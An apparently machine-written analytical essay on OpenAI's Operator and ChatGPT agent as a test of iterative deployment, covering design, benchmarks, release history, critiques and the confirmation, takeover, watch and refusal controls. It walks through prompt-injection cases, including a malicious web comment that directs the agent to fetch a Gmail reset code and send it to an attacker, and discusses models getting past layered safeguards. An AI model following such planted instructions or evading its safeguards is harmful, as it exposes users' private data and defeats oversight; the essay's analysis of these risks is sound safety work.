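# OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent launches as a test of iterative deployment

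## What did OpenAI release in January and July 2025?

Operator and ChatGPT agent were OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as clicking, typing and running code. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to a small group of paying users in the United States. On 17 July 2025 it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could do more and was available to more people. In 2026 it replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work.

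OpenAI presents such releases as iterative deployment, its policy of releasing increasingly capable systems in steps and using what it learns from each to make the next safer. Operator and ChatGPT agent are a convenient test of that policy because they came out six months apart and did overlapping work. OpenAI also published a system card, a document describing safety tests and safeguards, with each release, so some of the same measurements exist for both.

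### How Operator worked

Operator worked on a website's ordinary pages, using their buttons, menus and text fields, so it did not need an API, a channel that a site's owner sets up for other software. It ran in a remote browser that the user could take over at any moment. OpenAI built the underlying model, called Computer-Using Agent (CUA), on GPT-4o, which could already interpret images. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning, partly on demonstrations by human trainers, taught the model to read a screen and click accurately. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, then improved its reasoning and recovery from errors.

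OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the cycle the model ran through. The model receives a screenshot of the browser and writes out its reasoning about the next step, based on this screenshot and on earlier screenshots and actions. It then issues a command to click, scroll or type with a virtual mouse or keyboard. The cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

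Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) reported on the launch demonstration, in which a user uploaded a photograph of a handwritten shopping list and asked Operator to buy everything on it from Instacart, a grocery delivery service. The model gets the items from the photograph and uses its first screenshots to reach Instacart's front page. It then needs several rounds of screenshots and actions for each item. To add milk, for example, it clicks on the search box, types "milk", receives a screenshot of the results, picks a carton and clicks the button that adds it to the cart.

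None of this requires the user's approval. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, from a copy that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. They required a final confirmation before purchases, deletions, messages and other steps with outside effects, but told the model not to ask for confirmation before adding items to a cart. If Instacart requires a password, Operator should ask the user to take over the browser, and it takes no screenshots while the user types. The model then takes back control, goes to the checkout page and asks the user to confirm. It places the order only after the user approves.

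So the user's check comes late, after the model has already made a dozen small choices about what goes in the cart. The model did make errors that such a check could catch. Before launch, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food delivery order.

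An attacker could also make the order go wrong through prompt injection, which places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. Operator's design exposed it to this attack because every screenshot brought in text written by strangers, and a line in a product review could be worded exactly like a request from the user.

### A research preview for $200 a month

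At launch, Operator was available only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, through a separate website. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) called it a research preview, "meaning it has limitations and will evolve based on user feedback".

The system card gives a better reason for starting small than the launch post does. OpenAI had engaged outside red teamers in twenty countries to attack Operator before release and find its weaknesses. Because Operator acted on the live internet, OpenAI advised them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, and in some cases they built mock websites and emails to attack. OpenAI conceded that their findings might therefore miss the worst real-world risks, and cited this as a reason for a limited release with close monitoring. That is a sound argument for a preview, but a $200 price is a crude way to choose the test group, because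 it selects for people who are keen on the technology and probably more practised with it than later subscribers.

OpenAI also rated the model under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding which safeguards they require. Under the version then in force, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Operator met this condition, with a rating of "medium" for persuasion and "low" for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

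On 21 February OpenAI extended Operator to Pro users in Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and most other places where ChatGPT was available, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's AI agent Operator is now available for most Pro users* (2025) reported. Europe followed on 13 March, still at $200 a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). On 11 March OpenAI also offered the CUA model itself to selected developers, who could build it into their own software and run it outside a browser.

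### What the launch scores showed

OpenAI reported CUA's success rates on three public benchmarks. OSWorld tests control of a whole operating system. WebArena uses offline imitations of shops, forums and other sites, while WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps.

| Benchmark | CUA, January 2025 | Best earlier general computer-use model | Best earlier specialised web agent | Humans |
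|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

CUA's advance was narrower than "state of the art" suggests. It far outperformed earlier models that used only a screen, mouse and keyboard. But it scored only one point higher than agents built specially for the web on WebArena and matched them on WebVoyager, where, as OpenAI noted, most tasks are relatively simple. When OpenAI offered the model to developers in March, it cited the OSWorld score as a sign that CUA was not yet highly reliable on operating systems, and recommended human oversight.

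In a handful of trials in Operator itself, the model's success rate varied so much with the task and the wording that it would need supervision whatever its average score. It entered a seven-item shopping list into a to-do application in 10 out of 10 attempts, but found a suitable townhouse on a property site in 3 out of 10. When asked to find a London concert hall for a given day, it succeeded 3 times in 10. When the prompt included exact hours and a hint to use the site's filters, it succeeded 8 times in 10.

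All of these figures are now out of date. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), on 29 September 2026 the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, which is better at computer use than a model released one week earlier, and "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers.

### A new model in May

On 23 May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3, a newer model with stronger reasoning. The version for developers stayed on GPT-4o. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the safeguards kept the same layered design and that the new model had extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. The new model also had o3's coding ability, but OpenAI didn't give it access to a terminal, a text window for running commands on a computer.

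The two versions of Operator allow a fairly clean comparison because the product around the model stayed largely the same. Comparisons with the July launch are less clean because the model, the tools and the audience all changed together.

### What ChatGPT agent added

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the July product as combining Operator with deep research, an existing ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a report. Operator could not produce a detailed analysis, and deep research could not interact with sites or get past a login. OpenAI had noticed that many Operator requests were better suited to deep research. This is a clear example of learning from release, though OpenAI learned what users wanted from the product rather than how it might harm them.

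ChatGPT agent had its own virtual computer with Operator's visual browser, a faster text-only browser, a terminal, and connectors, which link ChatGPT to a user's accounts on services such as Gmail and Google Drive. One of OpenAI's sample requests was to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". Operator needed a shopping list, but the new agent could, in one task, read recipes in the text browser, find a free morning in the user's calendar through a connector, and place the order in the visual browser.

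OpenAI strengthened Operator's controls and added others for ChatGPT agent, but still concluded that the "overall risk profile is higher". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that a successful prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once.

Deep research exposed the agent to more text written by strangers, since it might read dozens of pages to answer a question rather than visit a single shop. Any of those pages may contain hostile instructions. Errors can also go unnoticed for longer. A user can see a wrong item in a cart at checkout, but may act on a false claim in a long report without noticing it.

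Connectors increased the amount of private data an attacker could steal. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it consult a calendar and recent emails. The agent comes across a malicious comment on a website, which directs it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's site. Operator could face a similar attack if its user had logged it into an email account, but a connector routinely gives the agent access to the inbox, even for a task like finding a restaurant. The agent might also disclose private details without an attacker's involvement, by mistakenly typing them into an online form. At launch, the connectors were read-only, and the user still had to log in through the browser for the agent to act on a site.

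The terminal lets the agent run code directly, which removed a limitation that had accidentally made Operator safer. In the January tests of whether the model could acquire resources on its own, Operator often failed because it had to read long strings, such as passwords for software, off the screen and made mistakes copying them. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, which did not have to work through a screen. A terminal can also send data out of the virtual computer, so at launch OpenAI restricted its network access to requests that fetch images and certain datasets. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations so that an attacker could not extract it.

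The July launch also reached more people. Pro users got access by the end of launch day, and Plus and Team subscribers over the next few days, with 400 messages a month for Pro and 40 for the others. Enterprise and Edu customers followed on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait. With a larger audience, even a rare error happens many times, and attackers have more reason to plant instructions on web pages. In January OpenAI had said it would expand access once it was confident in Operator's "safety and usability at scale". In July it did so with ChatGPT agent, a more powerful product than the Operator it had been trying out. As a precaution, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology.

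### From launch to retirement

ChatGPT agent lasted about a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours and handles logins and approvals somewhat differently. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*, the same announcement began the closure of Atlas, a web browser OpenAI had launched in October 2025.

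The end of ChatGPT agent is harder to date. OpenAI's help page now describes it as "no longer available" but gives no date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announce the retirement of Atlas and of group chats on 9 July, but contain no retirement notice for ChatGPT agent that summer. A subscriber, Bradleycooper, opened the thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* on OpenAI's community forum to report that the option had vanished from the menu. A support reply treated this as a fault under investigation. Later posters, who had by then tried ChatGPT Work, concluded that OpenAI had moved on from the agent.

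- 23 January 2025: OpenAI releases Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States.
- 21 February 2025: Pro users in most other countries outside Europe, and in the United Kingdom, get access.
- 11 March 2025: OpenAI offers the CUA model to selected developers.
- 13 March 2025: Operator reaches Pro users in the rest of Europe.
- 23 May 2025: A model based on o3 replaces the GPT-4o-based one in Operator.
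- 17 July 2025: OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent for Pro, Plus and Team users and announces that the Operator site will close within weeks.
- 8 August 2025: Enterprise and Edu customers get ChatGPT agent.
- 21 October 2025: OpenAI launches the Atlas browser.
- 9 July 2026: OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work and sets 9 August as the last day of Atlas.
- 25 August 2026: ChatGPT Work gains the ability to complete tasks on some websites that require a login.
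- 2026, exact date unannounced: OpenAI retires ChatGPT agent and directs its users to ChatGPT Work.

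## What does iterative deployment claim, and what would count as a test of it?

Iterative deployment is based on the idea that people who use an AI system will run into problems its developer could not find beforehand. OpenAI has defended this idea in several documents since 2019, but its reasons and its account of how the policy began have changed.

### From a withheld model to a policy

The policy grew out of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and could produce a page or more of coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the model because people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. It instead published a version about a twelfth of the size, called the decision "an experiment" and promised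 to discuss the strategy again in six months.

In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, as MIT Technology Review reported. It would publish larger and larger versions of the model, leaving time after each to study the effects. It released two intermediate versions, in May and August, and the full model in November. Selected research institutions could study the full model before its public release.

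The pauses produced findings relevant to the next release. In August OpenAI said it might still change its plan to publish the full model if a partner found something worrying or if people misused the version it had just released. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2. The scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the version from May, 6.72 for the one from August and 6.91 for the full model. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI became more inclined to publish. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. By November, however, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

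By then, delaying the full release of GPT-2 did little to restrict access to comparable models. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still completed the staged release to give the field a test case.

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, the file of learned parameters, so it could never take a version back, and its main control was to delay release. In 2020 it began to offer the next model, GPT-3, through an API instead. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could watch for misuse and cut off access, which made it much less risky to release a system first and correct it later.

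OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) applied the same thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that deploying weaker systems first would leave fewer situations with only one chance to get things right, and would let people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and said that OpenAI released new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people".

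### The argument of March 2025

*How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025 between the launches of Operator and ChatGPT agent, explains OpenAI's reasoning more fully by contrasting two views of AI development. In the discontinuous view, AI jumps from solving toy problems to transforming society, and developers can only practice for that moment by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. In the continuous view, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said it had moved from the discontinuous view to the continuous one, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

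Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI progress is continuous, so each system is a moderate step up from the last.
2. Lessons from today's system therefore carry over to the next.
3. The harms that today's system causes in the meantime are bearable.
4. So releasing today's system makes the next one safer.

OpenAI openly states the premises about continuity and about applying lessons from one system to the next. It leaves the premise about harm mostly implicit, although its 2023 remark about low stakes comes close to stating it.

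Progress was continuous across GPT-2's staged release because the stages were different sizes of the same model. Successive products can differ much more. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be that similar (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

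Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, goes further in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that AI undergoes phase changes, after which a developer's existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. Mowshowitz's plausible past examples include GPT-3, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and deep research, which later became part of ChatGPT agent.

Risk can also jump when the model improves only a little. For example, a developer can connect an agent to its user's inbox without any advance in AI, but an attacker using prompt injection could then steal much more.

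OpenAI itself did not expect continuity to last. In 2023 it wrote that AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that the transition would probably be fast in its final stages even if it started slowly. If that is right, continuity is least likely to hold for the most important systems.

Frequent releases do, however, make progress more gradual for everyone outside the company, who would otherwise see nothing for years and then suddenly meet a far stronger system. In 2023, OpenAI's core argument was that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one and that deployment was a way to bring it about. By 2025, OpenAI was treating gradual progress as a fact about AI, which is a stronger claim and harder to support.

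The best evidence on whether lessons carry over comes from GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company was particularly worried about political disinformation. People in past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of the text GPT-3 could generate.

In practice, OpenAI caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. A pilot study showed that the length limits had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger.

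The episode supports the claim that developers learn from use, because OpenAI's research had not prepared it for what it found. It is weaker evidence that lessons carry over from one release to the next. Much of the work on GPT-2 had concerned disinformation and propaganda, and the first safeguards on GPT-3 still reflected that concern after misuse had shifted to other areas.

OpenAI concedes part of this in its March 2025 text, which describes insights from earlier models or other training methods as "useful but not definitive for future systems". Mowshowitz worries that safety methods may stop working at the same time as failures become more dangerous, since greater capability could cause both.

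Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to OpenAI's layered safeguards, which are supposed to prevent an incident unless every layer fails. A model capable enough to get past one layer could probably get past the others, so in a crisis Mowshowitz would count all the extra layers together as about one more chance to prevent an incident. This objection concerns models that work against their safeguards, so it applies less to ordinary errors, such as a wrong item in a shopping cart, which a confirmation prompt can catch whatever the cause.

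**Are the early harms bearable?** Nolan also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Chaudhry objected that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

"Reckless" seems too strong a word for most of the mistakes Operator could make, since the typical error in OpenAI's trials was easy to undo. Still, some of the people harmed, such as a stranger who receives a misdirected email, never agreed to take part in a research preview.

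The premise fails for some harms. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, no lesson from the event would justify the harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses such dangers with thresholds that apply before release, so the company does not rely on learning from use for every kind of harm.

OpenAI has also said twice that its argument for iterative deployment could stop applying. In 2023 it wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment "could shift", for example if deployment empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race between developers. It would then "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment. In 2025 it said such changes might include testing a model only in secure settings, restricting it to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

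Neither document says what observation would show that the point had come. Without one, OpenAI can describe almost any release as iterative deployment and almost any restriction as the foreseen exception. Mowshowitz, who supports iterative deployment for now, considers it a good policy only if the developer also uses it to find out when to stop. In a statement that Mowshowitz quoted in 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested safeguards. This shows that OpenAI is prepared to slow down in at least one respect, but the decision was about training a model, while iterative deployment is a policy about releasing them.

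The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Even if progress is continuous, lessons carry over and harms are mild, release adds nothing to safety if the developer could have learned the same lessons in private. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspects something like this, and told Nolan that the March 2025 post was an excuse to release products without first properly sandboxing them (testing them in isolation). The experience with GPT-3 is a fair answer to Marcus, but it justifies only as much release as the learning requires. A trial with a few thousand users will reveal most common problems, but a rare attack may appear only once millions of people are using the product and are exposed to the attack.

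The argument also depends on the developer's acting on what it learns, and no theory of AI progress can guarantee that.

Finally, releasing a product has effects that have little to do with what the company learns from it. Mowshowitz points out that ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on AI, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. In 2023 OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the risks of deployment, but its 2025 argument does not include that risk.

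### The dispute over GPT-2

The sharpest criticism was of how OpenAI described its own past. The March 2025 text uses GPT-2 as its example of the exaggerated caution that comes from expecting a sudden leap to AGI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the original GPT-2 announcement, accused the company of rewriting history. According to Nolan, Brundage said that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said that "None of" the caution rested on expecting a sudden leap.

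OpenAI's publications from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The company defined staged release as a way to give people time to assess each model and to evaluate the effects of each stage, which is very close to what it now calls iterative deployment. The findings also influenced its decisions.

Brundage's version is slightly oversimplified, though. The February 2019 announcement contained no schedule for releasing larger versions, and OpenAI adopted the staged plan only three months later. OpenAI did treat GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal, hoping the test case would help the "developers of future powerful models", but a company can rehearse for stronger models without expecting them to arrive suddenly. OpenAI also wrote that February that it expected safety concerns about publication to "grow over time", which sounds like a forecast of gradual change.

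Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later had second thoughts about its caution. In a passage Willison quotes, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, though he was mainly concerned about giving powers to governments. Mowshowitz answers that the worry about GPT-2 only looks silly in hindsight, because nobody knew what the model would do, and the point of releasing it in steps was to find out while OpenAI could still stop. This seems right to me, since a sensible trial isn't a mistake just because it finds no harm.

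The dispute matters because it affects who bears the burden of proof. Brundage read the new account as setting up a burden under which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them, and called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. If the default is to release, whoever wants a delay must show that the system is dangerous, whereas a default of caution requires the developer to show that it is safe enough. Evidence about a new system is usually thin, so the default often determines whether it is released or delayed.

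OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the criticism, but it seems to have revised the passage. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2 and had treated such systems with "disproportionate" caution, while the current page has "initially didn't release" and "outsized". Adding "initially" makes the history more accurate but doesn't change the argument.

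The closest thing to a reply came a year later in *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive. Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. This is closer to Brundage's history because it treats GPT-2 as the origin of the policy, no longer as its opposite. Altman also writes that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax constraints as it gains evidence. Taken at face value, that puts the burden of proof back on whoever wants to loosen a safeguard. On Mowshowitz's point about stopping, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

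OpenAI's early work on web access, *WebGPT* (2021), explicitly argues that the burden of proof of safety for giving models access to the web should rise as they become more capable. Its research model could send queries to the Bing search engine and follow links, but it could not fill in forms, because it might have edited Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced tools that connected ChatGPT to outside services, and cited the company's "iterative deployment philosophy" as the reason for starting with a small set of users. Before the launch, red teamers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injections and send fraudulent emails, so OpenAI's own browsing plugin could only retrieve pages, and its code interpreter had no internet access. Companies such as Instacart could let ChatGPT take limited actions, but only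 through channels they had built for it. Operator removed that restriction in 2025. The sequence looks like iterative deployment, with each launch allowing somewhat more than the last, but it does not show whether the evidence of safety grew too.

### Five criteria

Two launches cannot show whether iterative deployment makes AI safer overall, because nobody can observe the world in which OpenAI kept its agents in the laboratory. They can show whether OpenAI did what the policy requires of it. Five criteria follow from the company's own texts and from the gaps in its argument:

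1. Exposure begins narrow and widens.
2. Use yields findings that testing had missed.
3. Those findings change the safeguards.
4. OpenAI loosens safeguards only on published evidence.
5. OpenAI can pause or reverse a release.

Exposure covers both the number of people who can use a system and the range of tasks it can do for them. A slow rollout is weak evidence of iterative deployment by itself, since companies also stagger launches to limit the load on their servers. How the developer uses the time between stages matters more. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes this interval as time for monitoring malicious use and researching harms, and notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

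The choice of early users also matters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release and suggests that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. Otherwise, auditors may seem to risk losing access if they report something unflattering.

Use counts as a source of findings only if it reveals something about harm that red teamers and evaluations had not. The misuse of GPT-3 meets this standard, as do the failures that OpenAI described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which its evaluations had missed and which appeared during limited internal use. OpenAI's discovery that people wanted Operator to do research does not, because it does not concern harm. A lack of findings is harder to interpret, since it may mean that a system is safe or that nobody looked hard enough. In discussing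 GPT-2, OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats.

A finding then has to change what OpenAI does. The clearest evidence is a safeguard that OpenAI added, strengthened or dropped, citing something it learned from use, as when the pilot study of GPT-3 undermined the case for length limits. A change that follows a launch may have other causes, such as a better model or complaints about too many interruptions.

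The requirement that OpenAI publish its evidence for loosening a safeguard goes beyond Altman's promise, which mentions evidence but not publication. Publication matters because OpenAI earns money from the products it is judging. This gives it a motive to remove safeguards that annoy customers, and outsiders can check its reasons only if they can see them. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is primarily a business decision that is, for now, also good for safety, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* likewise remarks that the approach suits the company's commercial strategy.

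OpenAI met this standard in 2019, when it published the credibility scores that inclined it to release the full GPT-2. In 2022 it fell short. It said it had ended the waiting list for its API after "building more confidence" in its ability to detect misuse, but gave no figures for how well it could detect it.

OpenAI has also paused a deployment before. On 3 July 2023 it switched off a test version of web browsing in ChatGPT, as Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* (2023) reported. Users had found that it could show them articles from behind paywalls. OpenAI said it wanted to "do right by content owners", according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall access flaw*. The feature came back about three months later, at first only for paying customers, according to Fortune (2023).

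Not every developer keeps this option. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. OpenAI kept Operator and ChatGPT agent on its own servers, so it could in principle switch them off at any time. Doing so would stop further harm but would not undo past harm, such as an attacker having read a user's email. Pausing an established product would cost OpenAI more than pausing a test version, so an actual pause is better evidence than the ability to pause.

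### What "maturing" and "replaced" mean

The policy is maturing if OpenAI keeps meeting these criteria while the safeguards change. Fewer confirmation prompts, for example, would be consistent with this if OpenAI had published measurements showing that a better safeguard now caught the same errors. Restricting a system to trusted users would be too, if experience with earlier releases had shown that wider access was dangerous. OpenAI allowed for that possibility in both 2023 and 2025.

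Iterative deployment has been replaced if OpenAI no longer relies on lessons from use to decide who gets a system and how to protect them. OpenAI could instead follow commercial demand, releasing new capabilities to everyone at once and removing safeguards without publishing a reason. Or it could become more cautious, relying on tests before release to decide what to allow and giving little weight to experience with users. This might well be safer than iterative deployment, but it would still be a different policy.

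Some of these criteria distinguish the cases better than others. Almost any software company starts with a small group of users, fixes the faults they report and can withdraw a feature that goes wrong. Publishing the evidence before loosening a safeguard is less common and less convenient, so it is a better indication of whether safety is guiding the decision. If OpenAI publishes nothing, it may still have evidence, but outsiders have no grounds for calling the policy mature. The answer may also differ between safeguards, since OpenAI could learn a great deal about prompt injection from its users while relying almost entirely on testing before release for biological risks.

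## Which steps did the agents leave to the user, and how reliably?

Both agents relied on the user to prevent some of their errors. OpenAI's launch post for Operator lists four controls, all of which ChatGPT agent kept: confirmation prompts, takeover mode, watch mode and refusals of certain tasks. The first three work only if the user does something, such as approving a purchase, typing a password or watching the agent work in an inbox.

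OpenAI sorted the tasks a user might set, and the actions they involve, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it, then used this to decide which control applied where. Buying a pair of shoes, for example, involves searching a shop, going to its checkout page and completing the purchase. The agent needs approval to complete the purchase because that is the only step that costs money. OpenAI ruled out tasks it considered too risky even with approval, such as buying or selling stocks.

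### Confirmation prompts

The user gets a confirmation prompt to approve a final step that has outside effects, but not an intermediate step such as adding an item to a cart. The instructions that Willison quotes cover purchases, deletions, messages, appointments, edits to data, changes to accounts and moving files.

The agent does all the preparation before asking the user to confirm an action. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks Operator to delete every email under a Gmail label for GitHub notifications. Operator opens Gmail, finds the label and selects the emails. It then tells the user that it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed. The user can look over the selection before anything is deleted.

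This design works well for catching errors visible on the last screen. All five of the more serious errors in OpenAI's January trial ended in a step that the rules cover, and a user who read the recipient's address or the date of the medication reminder could have stopped them.

A confirmation prompt at the end is much less useful for errors that happen earlier and leave no trace. A checkout page lists what is in the cart, but it doesn't show a cheaper brand that the agent passed over or an item it failed to find. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares prompts at intermediate steps with a single prompt at the end, which it describes as the baseline in current agents. One of its test cases, drawn from real agent failures, is a shopping agent that did not replace an out-of-stock item, which a user could notice at checkout only by remembering the whole list.

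A prompt may also repeat the agent's mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that likewise asks for approval before irreversible actions. One participant ordering a pizza had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A user who reads the agent's summary carefully but doesn't check the page will approve an order like this one.

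It is also unclear what happens when the user doesn't answer. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of agent products hosted at MIT, ChatGPT agent can ask for feedback and in some cases carry on without it. The entry does not specify whether those cases include final steps such as purchases.

### Takeover mode

Takeover mode is for entering information that the agent should never see. Operator was supposed to hand the browser to the user for passwords, payment details and any CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep automated software out). Its settings, reproduced in *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, included an instruction not to ask for credentials or payment methods "unless absolutely necessary".

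The agent takes no screenshots while the user types a password, so the password never enters the text and images the model works from, and neither a mistake nor an attack can extract it from there. But once the user has logged in, the website treats the agent's browser as the user's. OpenAI's help page warns that a signed-in agent can read emails and files, share files and change account settings. An attacker doesn't need the password to read a user's email if the agent is already in the inbox and follows the attacker's instructions.

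The agent's access could also outlast the task, because cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in to a site, persisted between sessions. A user who signed in to an email account on Monday to find a receipt might have left it open to the agent during an unrelated task on Friday. OpenAI advised users to log out when finished and to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. That is sensible advice, but it leaves users with a chore after the task is done, when they have the least reason to think about it.

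### Watch mode

Watch mode covers some of what takeover does not. It let Operator work on email and financial sites only while the user was watching. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused and displayed a warning that named the site and let the user either keep the task paused or monitor it. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode turned on when the visual browser entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task.

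A user who is watching can stop the agent when it opens the wrong conversation or selects the wrong label, well before any confirmation prompt. Watch mode is therefore also a backup when the agent fails to ask for confirmation, but only on sensitive sites. It would not activate if the agent put the wrong item in a grocery cart. In July it also applied only to the visual browser, so it did not cover email that the agent read through a connector.

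The software can detect when a user leaves, but not when a user who is still there stops paying attention. Users also may not want to stay. OpenAI advertised Operator as able to run several tasks at once, and 8 of the 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do something else while the agent worked.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how people supervise Operator. Dark patterns are deceptive designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers built 16 imitation websites, each with one dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. Participants could show disagreement by pausing the recording or skipping the rest of it.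 Letting it play counted as approval.

Participants overseeing Operator avoided the trick more often than those working alone on ten of the sites, equally often on four and less often on two. When settings were selected in advance, the share who avoided it rose from 33% to 80%. Operator probably accounts for some of that improvement, since it had been the most resistant to such tricks of six agents in an earlier phase. The study compared people overseeing Operator with people working alone, so it can't show how much the people added to Operator's own performance.

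The participants' supervision was narrow. One accepted the trash bags Operator had picked and, on going back to the site, noticed that they might be too small. Another had not seen the other products because the agent "clicked one for me". Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why Operator had made a choice. Participants typically stepped in at Operator's first unexpected move, for example when it didn't scroll through the terms and conditions, and otherwise let it carry on. But they almost always examined what it had done when it explicitly asked for confirmation, which suggests that people pay more attention when asked a direct question than when expected to keep watch.

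### Refusals

OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant. Its instructions also ruled out tasks related to alcohol, cigarettes, controlled substances, weapons, gambling and song lyrics. Willison guesses that lyrics were included because the music industry is quick to sue.

Refusal is the only one of the four controls that still works when the user isn't paying attention or wants to do harm. It doesn't prevent errors in the tasks the agent still performs, such as Operator ordering the wrong groceries.

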